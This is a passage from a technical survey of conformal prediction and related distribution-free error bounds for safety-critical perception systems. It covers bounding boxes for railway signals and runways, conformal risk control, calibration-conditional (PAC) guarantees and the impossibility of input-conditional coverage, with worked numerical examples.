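In the example, the threshold becomes about 1.96, which gives half-widths of 1 metre for near obstacles and 3.9 metres for far ones. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) extends its conformal methods to produce bands whose width varies locally. The estimate $\hat{\sigma}$ can come from a second model trained to predict the size of the first model's errors. The coverage guarantee holds even if $\hat{\sigma}$ is poor, but the intervals will then be too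 wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

Even a perfect estimate of the average error may not be enough. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) illustrates a case where the average absolute error is the same for every input but large errors are more common for some inputs than for others. For example, a sensor might always be wrong by 1 metre on dry roads, but on wet roads be exact eleven times in twelve and wrong by 12 metres otherwise. The average error is 1 metre on both, so dividing the errors by it changes nothing. If the two kinds of road are equally common, a 95% interval of plus or minus 1 metre always contains the true value on dry roads but misses it one time in twelve on wet ones.

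Conformalized quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly. Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). A quantile is the value that the true number falls below with a given probability. For $\alpha = 0.1$, engineers train one model $\hat{q}_{lo}$ to predict the 5% quantile and another, $\hat{q}_{hi}$, to predict the 95% quantile. The training loss penalises errors unequally: for the 95% quantile, an underestimate costs 19 times as much as an overestimate of the same size. These models have no guarantee of their own, so the calibration set supplies a correction:

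$$s(x, y) = \max\{\hat{q}_{lo}(x) - y, \; y - \hat{q}_{hi}(x)\}, \qquad C(x) = \big[\hat{q}_{lo}(x) - \hat{q}, \; \hat{q}_{hi}(x) + \hat{q}\big].$$

The score is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the predicted range, and it is negative if the value falls inside. If the models predict a range from 37 to 42 metres and the threshold is 0.6, the interval runs from 36.4 to 42.6 metres. The threshold is negative when the original ranges were too wide, and a threshold of $-0.4$ would shrink the interval to between 37.4 and 41.6 metres. The interval need not be symmetric around a central estimate, so it suits errors that are larger in one direction.

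In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that this method typically gave tighter intervals than another method that combines quantile regression with conformal prediction. However, this method adds the same correction to every interval. If the quantile models are accurate in sunshine but far too narrow in fog, the correction will be too large in sunshine and too small in fog.

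### Several outputs at once

A pedestrian's position on a map has two coordinates, and a box around an object in an image has four sides. A 95% interval for each coordinate or side does not guarantee 95% coverage for all of them together, because any one of the intervals can miss the true value.

The simplest solution is to compute a separate interval for each of $m$ outputs with a miss rate of $\alpha/m$. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual miss rates, which is $\alpha$. This is the union bound, and statisticians call the adjustment a Bonferroni correction. The correction is conservative when several outputs tend to miss together, since the sum counts such cases more than once. It also needs more calibration data. For the four sides of a box and $\alpha = 0.1$, each side has a miss rate of 2.5%, which requires at least 39 examples instead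 of 9.

Taking the largest scaled error as a single score avoids the correction:

$$s(x, y) = \max_j \frac{|y_j - \hat{f}_j(x)|}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the typical error of output $j$. The scaling matters when the outputs have different units, such as metres and degrees. The method needs only one threshold, so coverage stays close to the target however the errors are related. The maximum can also run over the time steps of a predicted path, which gives a prediction tube, a region meant to contain the whole true path.

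Both methods produce a rectangular region. For a position, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe a score equal to the length of the error vector, which produces a disc. An ellipse can fit better, because a camera usually judges direction more accurately than distance, so its position errors spread out along the line of sight. The score for an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, is

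$$s(x, y) = \sqrt{(y - \hat{f}(x))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y - \hat{f}(x))},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how large the errors are and how they vary together. Suppose the two coordinates have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a correlation of 0.9. For $\alpha = 0.05$, separate intervals with a union bound give a square of about 20 square metres, whereas the ellipse covers about 8. Coverage holds even if $\Sigma$ is inaccurate, provided that engineers estimate it on data outside the calibration set.

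### Margins around detected boxes

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. It removes near-duplicates and discards boxes below a confidence threshold. To calibrate a bound on the boxes, engineers first match each annotated object to a predicted box, usually requiring a minimum overlap. A useful score is then the smallest margin, in pixels, that makes the predicted box contain the true one:

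$$s = \max\{\hat{x}_{\min} - x_{\min}, \; \hat{y}_{\min} - y_{\min}, \; x_{\max} - \hat{x}_{\max}, \; y_{\max} - \hat{y}_{\max}\}.$$

The hats mark the predicted sides. The score is one-sided because a box that is slightly too large still contains the object. Engineers can also divide each error by the predicted width or height, which gives large boxes larger margins.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) tests these margins on railway signals. The dataset has 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines, filmed from the driver's position, with 3,508 signals marked by hand. Frames are at least five seconds apart to avoid repeating the same signal. With a 90% target and margins in pixels, the union bound over four sides gave 95% to 100% coverage across five detectors, and the maximum score gave 92% to 99%.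 The maximum score also produced smaller boxes for all five. For DiffusionDet, it cut the average stretch (roughly the factor by which the sides of a box grow) from 1.88 to 1.53.

This guarantee applies only to objects that the detector found and the engineers matched to its predicted boxes. If a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians, a 90% bound means about 54 of the enlarged boxes contain their pedestrian. The calculation leaves out the other 40 pedestrians. A detector that reports only the objects it locates easily can therefore have smaller margins.

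The limitation matters less for runway detection, where the object is large and the aircraft is already heading towards it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies a landing system that finds the runway, crops the image around it, locates the corners and calculates the aircraft's position. The crop must contain the whole runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible.

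Zouzou and colleagues trained two detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on a mixture of synthetic and real ones. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which requires only a large overlap between the predicted and true boxes. They scored about 1% on a stricter version that also requires the predicted box to contain the whole runway. Adding conformal margins that averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57%. The coverage target was only 70%, and actual coverage was 74% to 77%, so about one crop in four still cut off part of the runway. With their union bound, a 99% target would require larger margins and at least 399 matched runways for calibration.

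The bound also applies only to landing approaches like those in the calibration data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) specifies operating conditions for vision-based landing, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents an enlarged set of landing images, notes that earlier landing systems typically relied on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely described their operating conditions in detail. Without those details, an airline cannot tell whether a published coverage figure applies to its own airports.

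*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that predicts, for each image, the location of each runway point and an uncertainty for that location. A check adapted from satellite navigation rejects faulty outputs at run time. Even if the uncertainties are well calibrated on test images, they do not carry a finite-sample guarantee like that of conformal prediction.

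### Conformal risk control

To bound missed objects, engineers need a measure of error that includes them. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from the probability of a miss to the expected value of a loss, such as the share of pedestrians in an image that the detector misses. A setting $\lambda$ controls how cautious the system is. For example, the detector could keep every box with a confidence of at least $1 - \lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ then keeps more boxes, so the share of missed pedestrians cannot rise.

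Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration image $i$, $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ the average over all $n$ images, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest setting that satisfies the following condition:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha\right\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat{\lambda})\big] \leq \alpha.$$

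With 999 images, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the losses can total at most 99, because $(99 + 1)/1000 = 0.1$. The added 1 is the largest loss the new image could have, so the average over all 1,000 images is at most 0.1 whatever the new image's loss is. Since the new image is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss is also at most 0.1. If the loss is 1 when the prediction set omits the truth and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

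In one experiment, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used 4,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, to limit the share of object classes that a network failed to list. With a target of 10%, the share averaged 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the average, so the share can be somewhat above 10% for an individual calibration set.

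An expected loss can also hide dangerous concentrations of misses. A detector with an average loss of 10% might find everyone in nine images and miss everyone in the tenth. Images without pedestrians make the problem worse, because their loss is normally zero. If only 5% of images contain a pedestrian, a detector that misses every pedestrian has an average loss of 5% and meets a 10% limit. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on images that contain at least one pedestrian, and the bound then applies to such images.

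The theorem also requires that the loss never rises as $\lambda$ increases and that every image's loss is at most $\alpha$ at the most cautious setting. The share of boxes that are false alarms does not meet the first requirement, because it can rise or fall as the detector keeps more boxes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved that when a loss fails this requirement, the true risk can exceed the limit and come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss.

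They also gave a fix, which replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the result very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with a gentler correction that adjusts only the average loss. The gentler correction has only an asymptotic guarantee, which holds in the limit as the calibration set grows and not for a particular number of images.

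### Missed railway signals

The railway study by Andéol and colleagues used split conformal prediction for matched boxes and conformal risk control for whole images. The whole-image losses need no matching and also count signals the detector missed. The detectors kept a fixed confidence threshold of 0.3, and $\lambda$ set the margin around every box. One loss was the share of signals in an image that the enlarged boxes did not fully cover, and a more lenient loss was the average share of each signal's area left uncovered. The table gives the average stretch needed for a 10% limit, using margins in pixels. Average precision, a standard measure of detector quality, is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms.

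| Detector | Average precision | Matched signals only | All signals, full coverage | All signals, area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 1.35 | No valid margin | No valid margin |
| DETR | 0.29 | 1.81 | No valid margin | No valid margin |
| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

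YOLOv5m looked best when only matched signals counted, because it reported few boxes and placed them accurately. When missed signals also counted, the original version had no valid margin, because an image without boxes has nothing to enlarge. Retraining made a bound possible, but the boxes had to grow to 13 times their original width and height. A box that large may cover much of the image and is of little use to a train for locating the signal.

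The retrained DETR left 12% of signals uncovered on average, above the 10% limit. With 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing, the excess is about one and a half standard deviations, so it could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the researchers selected the images by running a detector over the videos and keeping frames in which it found something, even with low confidence. Signals that this detector overlooked completely may be missing from the data, so the true share of missed signals on a railway could be higher.

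### Calibrating the threshold and margins together

A fixed confidence threshold can make a bound impossible, as it did for two of the railway detectors. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the threshold first, then the box margins and the sets of labels. Lowering the threshold adds boxes and changes which box is the closest match for each object, so the later losses can rise unexpectedly. The method therefore uses the conservative fix for losses that can rise. The proof also requires two versions of the threshold, one for operation and a slightly less cautious one for calibrating the later steps.

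The losses for the threshold require only that there are enough boxes, wherever they are. Three boxes on lamp posts would satisfy this step in an image of three pedestrians. The margin step does take location into account. It matches a missed pedestrian to some other box, which must grow until it reaches the pedestrian, so misses appear as large margins.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues tested the method on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They allowed an expected loss of 5% for box location and 5% for labels, which limits the larger of the two losses to 10% on average. The measured risk was at or below 10% in the main comparison. For DETR, the smallest stretch was 1.06, with a lenient loss based on area, and the smallest label sets averaged 1.04 labels, but no setting achieved both. Matching objects to boxes by location kept the boxes small but gave sets of 44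 of the 80 classes, while matching by label kept the sets small but stretched the boxes about 15 times. A mixture of the two gave a stretch of 1.4 and sets of about 9 labels.

The stricter threshold loss also left about 26 boxes per image. The method does not limit false alarms, and Andéol, Mossina and colleagues found that the conservative fix generally fails for false alarms because the adjusted loss remains too high at every setting. A car could therefore brake for pedestrians who are not there. The researchers also acknowledge that calibrating on COCO's validation images may break the theorem's assumptions, since developers may have used the same images to choose between versions of the detectors.

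### Gaussian-process bounds

Gaussian processes offer another kind of error bound, which engineers often use to learn an unknown physical effect, such as the force of wind on a drone. A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the outputs should be at two nearby inputs. Given some measurements, it produces an estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the measured points. If the measurements have no noise, the true function $f$ satisfies

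$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \leq B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$ associated with the kernel, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Noise adds a further term to the multiplier, and the bound then holds with a chosen probability.

Unlike conformal coverage, this bound holds for every input at once and not just on average. It also does not require exchangeable inputs, so a robot can choose where to measure next. However, the engineer must know $B$. If $\sigma(x)$ is 0.3 newtons and the engineer assumes $B = 2$, the bound is 0.6 newtons. But if the true norm is 6, the error could be as large as 1.8 newtons.

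Measurements alone cannot confirm the assumed value. If a drone measures the wind every metre as it flies past a building, a narrow gust between two measurement points would leave the data unchanged but could make the norm arbitrarily large. The engineer has to rule out such gusts from knowledge of the physics. A conformal interval does not require a limit on how sharply the function varies. It can still use the Gaussian process, with $\sigma(x)$ as the estimated spread in a scaled residual. The interval's width then varies with the distance from earlier measurements, but its average coverage depends on the calibration and new examples being exchangeable.

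## What is the stated probability taken over?

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over new inputs and over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. A carmaker draws only one calibration set, computes a threshold from it, and uses that threshold in every car for millions of images. If the calibration images happened to be easier than usual, the threshold is too low and the whole fleet has low coverage. More driving does not correct this, because every prediction uses the same threshold.

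Calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage achieved with the calibration set actually used. A marginal guarantee of 90% would still hold if half of all possible calibration sets gave 95% coverage and the other half gave 85%.

### An experiment with small calibration sets

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how much coverage varies between calibration sets. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue in nine classes and divided the remaining images into two parts. They split the first part into many calibration sets of 10 to 200 images, computed a threshold from each, and measured each threshold's coverage on the second part.

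Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theorem requires, but 19% of the ten-image calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. No 200-image set gave coverage that low.

This finding depends on the size of the calibration set, not on the medical setting, so the same calculation would apply to traffic signs. With ten examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $\lceil 11 \times 0.9 \rceil = 10$, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which happens with probability $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. With 200 examples, the probability of coverage below 85% is about 1.5%.

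### The distribution of coverage

The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of coverage for any $n$. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one source and the scores are continuous, so no two are equal. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that the true label of a new input scores at most $s$. A system with threshold $\hat{q}$ then has coverage $F(\hat{q})$.

Each value $F(S_i)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a score lands in the lowest 30% of its distribution 30% of the time, and likewise for any other percentage. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, so coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers. For that number to lie near $u$, $k-1$ of the others must lie below $u$ and $n-k$ above it, which gives the density

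$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}.$$

This is a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Writing $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, gives $k = n+1-l$, so

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l, \; l).$$

The network and the data do not appear in this formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, even if scores can tie, coverage is no more likely to fall below any given level than under a Beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$. The table shows the distribution for $\alpha = 0.1$.

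| Calibration examples | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | Chance of coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 84.8% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.3 points | 89.5% | 50% |

A larger calibration set brings coverage closer to 90%, but coverage still falls below 90% about half the time, because engineers set the threshold so that coverage averages 90% across calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage, while the lower tail determines how often engineers draw a calibration set that gives low coverage.

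Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. The relative error in the miss rate is larger when $\alpha$ is smaller. With 1,000 examples and a target miss rate of 1%, one calibration set in twenty gives a true miss rate of about 1.6% or more. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many examples engineers need to keep coverage close to a 90% target with 95% probability. They need 128 to be within 5 points, 3,448 to be within 1 point, and 13,821 to be within half a point.

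Engineers can also measure the coverage of their own threshold on fresh labelled examples. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that this estimate converges to the calibration-conditional coverage, but that a small test set adds random variation. With 1,000 examples for calibration and 1,000 for testing, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 from calibration alone. An observed coverage of 88% would therefore not show that the software has a bug.

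### A guarantee with two levels

A carmaker that calibrates once needs a statement about its own threshold. The usual form has two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{calibration set}}\Big( P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \geq 1-\alpha \Big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of the calibration sets that engineers might draw give at least 90% coverage. Computer scientists call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to the confidence $1-\delta$ and "approximately correct" to the coverage $1-\alpha$. Statisticians have studied tolerance regions, which have this property, since at least the 1940s.

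Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction already provides such a guarantee if engineers run it with a miss rate $\alpha'$ somewhat below $\alpha$. The argument needs only a count. Call a score extreme if it lies in the highest $\alpha$ share of the true score distribution. The threshold is the $l$-th largest calibration score, where $l$ is now $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha' \rfloor$. Coverage falls below $1-\alpha$ exactly when this score is not extreme, which means that at most $l-1$ calibration scores are extreme. The number of extreme scores has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. Therefore

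$$P(\text{coverage} < 1-\alpha) = P\big(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \leq l-1\big).$$

Engineers can choose the largest $l$ that keeps this probability at or below $\delta$. Alternatively, they can use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to fall below its expected value. It limits the probability above to $e^{-2n(\alpha-\alpha')^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha'$ gives

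$$\alpha' = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.039, so $\alpha' = 0.061$ and the threshold is the 940th smallest score. The uncorrected threshold is the 901st. The exact binomial calculation allows $l = 85$, so the 916th smallest score is enough. The next table repeats the comparison for other values of $n$ and includes the marginal coverage of each threshold.

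| Calibration examples | Hoeffding threshold | Marginal coverage | Exact binomial threshold | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | – | 96th score | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 940th score | 93.9% | 916th score | 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,124th score | 91.2% | 9,050th score | 90.5% |

With 100 examples, the Hoeffding correction is 0.122, which exceeds the allowed miss rate, so the formula gives no usable threshold. With 1,000 examples, the correction is far larger than necessary. The chance that the 940th score gives less than 90% coverage is below one in 100,000, although the engineer accepted one in twenty. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same correction for every value of $\alpha$, even though the number of rare events varies less than the number of common ones. The formula fits on one line, but a computer can evaluate the exact binomial probability almost instantly.

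With 200 calibration examples and the ordinary 90% threshold, the exact calculation gives coverage of at least 86% with 95% confidence. This is more encouraging than the view of Kladny and colleagues, who doubt that two-level guarantees are useful unless the calibration set is very large. A hospital studying a rare disease may be unable to collect even 200 labelled cases, but a carmaker can usually collect thousands of images. The required sample size becomes a serious obstacle when the allowed failure probability is very small.

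The result also depends on holding out a separate calibration set. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) noted that no comparable finite-sample result was then known for distribution-free methods other than split conformal prediction. An engineer who switches to another conformal method to save data cannot assume the two-level guarantee carries over.

### Two levels in a simulated car

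*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) compares thresholds with and without the Hoeffding correction. In its simulation, a car follows another car and limits its acceleration according to how hard the car in front might brake. The controller is not given the distribution of that braking, so it estimates a bound from 10,000 sampled accelerations. Each of the 10,000 trials used a new calibration set, which was kept fixed for 1,000 time steps.

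A trial succeeded if, in at least 80% of cases that started from a safe state, the car met its safety condition for the next ten steps. The required success rate was 85%. With the ordinary marginal threshold, 52.23% of trials succeeded, close to the 50% expected from the Beta distribution. With the correction, 99.97% succeeded.

The correction raised the assumed braking of the car in front from an average of 1.56 to 2.10 metres per second squared and lowered the permitted acceleration of the following car by the same amount. Most of this extra caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, since the exact binomial calculation for the same confidence would give a braking bound of about 1.64. The simulation drew a new, independent acceleration every hundredth of a second, whereas a real driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking.

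### PAC prediction sets

Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) applied the binomial calculation to deep networks in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*. Their method finds the largest number of calibration misses compatible with the chosen $\alpha$ and $\delta$, then picks the smallest sets with no more than that many misses. For $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows 84 misses, which gives the same threshold as the 916th score. They state that their theorem is equivalent to one of Vovk's.

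The ImageNet experiment used 20,000 calibration images, a maximum miss rate of 1%, and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000. The binomial rule permits about 140 misses among these images. A standard learning-theory bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension gave no valid prediction sets, because its correction of 3.5 percentage points was larger than the allowed miss rate. Hoeffding's correction would have been 1.7 points, which is also too large.

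The sizes of the sets depended much more on the miss rate than on $\delta$, because $\delta$ has little effect on the threshold. In the smaller example, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% moves the threshold only from the 916th score to the 929th. A designer can therefore make a bad calibration set very unlikely while enlarging the prediction sets only slightly, provided that the calibration examples are independent and resemble the data in operation.

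### Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, extended the two-level guarantee from misses to other losses, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector overlooks. The risk $R(\lambda)$ is the expected loss at setting $\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives larger sets and never a larger loss. The method uses the calibration data to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk for each $\lambda$, then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the bound is below $\alpha$ at that $\lambda$ and every larger one. The risk at the chosen $\lambda$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

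Choosing $\lambda$ on the same data that produced the bounds is valid because the risk can only fall as $\lambda$ rises. Let $\lambda^*$ be the setting at which the true risk equals $\alpha$. If the true risk at the chosen setting exceeds $\alpha$, that setting lies below $\lambda^*$, so the upper bound at $\lambda^*$ must have been less than $\alpha$, the true risk there. Since $\lambda^*$ does not depend on the calibration data, this happens with probability at most $\delta$.

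Conformal risk control limits only the average risk over calibration sets, so it permits larger calibration losses than the two-level guarantee. For about 1,000 images and a 10% limit, it allows those losses to total 99, while the two-level guarantee with a Hoeffding bound and $\delta = 0.05$ allows only about 61. Bates and colleagues present the Hoeffding version mainly as an illustration. They recommend the exact binomial bound for losses that are either 0 or 1. For other losses, they recommend a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary, which performed best in their experiments.

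For losses that can rise as well as fall, such as the share of false alarms, the argument about $\lambda^*$ fails. Learn then Test, a later method from several of the same researchers, tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds $\alpha$ for each candidate setting. It computes a p-value for each setting and corrects for the number of tests. Engineers may then use any setting whose hypothesis is rejected. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these settings have risk at most $\alpha$.

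### Reusing the calibration data

All these results assume that the engineer fixed the network and the score before seeing the calibration data. In practice, a team may calibrate several networks on the same images and deploy the one with the smallest prediction sets. This favours good networks, but also networks whose thresholds came out too low by chance, because either can make the sets small.

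Suppose a team calibrates 20 equally good networks with unrelated errors on 1,000 images, with a 90% target, and selects the one with the smallest prediction sets. Each network's coverage follows the Beta distribution above, and the lowest of the 20 averages about 88%, or about 84% with only 100 images. If the networks are equally good in every other respect, the one with the smallest sets has the lowest coverage. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so the drop in coverage is usually smaller, but the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the selected network.

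Tuning $\alpha$ on the calibration data, as Boursinos and Koutsoukos did, also breaks the guarantee. The simplest fix for both problems is to make a fresh split of the labelled examples, using one set to choose the network, the score and $\alpha$, and a second set only to compute the threshold. Park and colleagues do this with temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on separate data from the threshold. The split leaves a smaller calibration set, and halving it from 2,000 to 1,000 examples increases the standard deviation of coverage from about 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

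A team without spare data can correct for the number of candidate networks. If it fixes $m$ networks in advance and calibrates each with $\delta/m$ in place of $\delta$, then by the union bound all $m$ reach their target with probability at least $1-\delta$. The team may then choose any of them for any reason. In the example with 1,000 images, the allowed number of misses falls from 84 for one network to 75 for ten and about 70 for a hundred.

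A different correction, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, holds even if the engineer picks $\alpha$ after seeing the scores. The inequality bounds the error of an observed distribution at every point at once. Its one-sided form has the same margin as Hoeffding's inequality, which is wider than necessary for a single fixed value. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true miss rate is therefore at most $\alpha' + 0.039$ for every $\alpha'$ simultaneously.

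These corrections do not help if engineers see which calibration images their network gets wrong, retrain it to fix those errors and calibrate again on the same images. The new network then depends on the calibration data and was not on any list of candidates fixed beforehand. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of versions therefore does not restore the guarantee, and the engineers need new labelled examples to calibrate the new network.

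In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) first calibrated a rule that switches a simulated overtaking car from its ordinary controller to a learned safety controller. They then ran the finished system from new starting positions and counted its failures. Their proof sets $\alpha$ from the number of failures $k$ in $N$ runs, but the theorem it uses requires a fixed $\alpha$. However, the lower percentiles of their final distribution, $\text{Beta}(N-k, k+1)$, equal the standard exact binomial lower limits for a success rate, which are valid without choosing $\alpha$. Two failures in 50 new runs would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system succeeds at least 88% of the time.

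## Does the stated error rate hold for each kind of input?

Suppose a sign reader's prediction sets contain the true label for 97% of daytime inputs and 57% of nighttime inputs. If 95% of inputs arrive by day and 5% at night, average coverage is $0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.57 = 0.95$. The carmaker can truthfully state a miss rate of 5%, but someone who drives only at night faces a miss rate of 43%.

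Marginal coverage places only a weak limit on the miss rate within a group. The misses in a group cannot outnumber all misses, so for a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of inputs,

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{group}) \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a night share of 5%, the limit on the night error rate is 100%, so every prediction set at night could omit the true label. More calibration data of the same kind does not help, and neither does a two-level guarantee, because in both cases the guarantee still covers only the error rate averaged over day and night.

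Dangerous situations are often rare, and rare inputs tend to have the worst coverage. Few of them appear in the training data, so the network makes larger errors on them. They also make up little of the calibration set, so they have little effect on the threshold. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, give an example in which keeping prediction sets small on average reduces coverage for rare inputs. The input $x$ and the true value $y$ are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs $(x, y)$ is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. At the common input $x = 0$, the disc gives an interval of plus or minus 2.15, which covers 97% of true values. At $x = 2$ the interval covers only 56%, and beyond 2.15 it is empty. Since $y$ does not depend on $x$, the sensible interval is plus or minus 1.64 for every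 input.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Input-conditional coverage is the coverage for a particular input or kind of input. In its strictest form, the requirement is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

for every distribution of the data and almost every input $x$, where "almost every" permits exceptions with a total probability of zero. Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method for regression can meet this requirement, and Vovk proved a version that also covers classification. Their results concern inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a distance measured with unlimited precision. At almost every such input, a method that meets the requirement behaves as follows:

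- **Classification:** each possible label belongs to the prediction set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whether or not it is plausible.
- **Regression:** the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

For the 43-class sign reader with $\alpha = 0.1$, that means prediction sets of at least 38.7 labels on average, about as many as random scores would give.

The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in a range of inputs so narrow that the labelled data almost certainly contain no example from it. In the first world, signs in this range have their ordinary labels. In the second, they are all "limit 80". The labelled data almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method produces the same sets. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, those sets must include "limit 80" with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They must therefore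 include it about as often in the first world, where it may be absurd. The same argument works for each of the other 42 labels. For regression, the true values in the second world are spread evenly over an enormous interval, so any set of limited length misses nearly all of them.

A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so the exact same image could in principle appear twice. The argument still holds approximately for any image too improbable to appear in the data, which includes practically every photograph of a road.

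A method can meet the requirement, but only in a useless way. For example, it could ignore the input and list every label with probability $1-\alpha$, returning an empty set otherwise. The theorem does not rule out that an ordinary method has 95% coverage at every input on real roads, but engineers cannot establish this from a finite sample without assuming something about the distribution. If the probability density is sufficiently regular, a method by Lei and Wasserman has coverage at each input that approaches the target as the data grow. In *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), Zhang and Candès get approximate coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

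### Coverage for every large group

A carmaker might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Barber, Candès and colleagues, shows that even this weaker goal requires much wider prediction sets. An easy way to reach it is to keep the overall miss rate at or below $\alpha\delta$. Any group with share $\delta$ or more then has a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, even if all the misses fall in that group. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the engineer runs the ordinary method with a coverage target of 99.5%.

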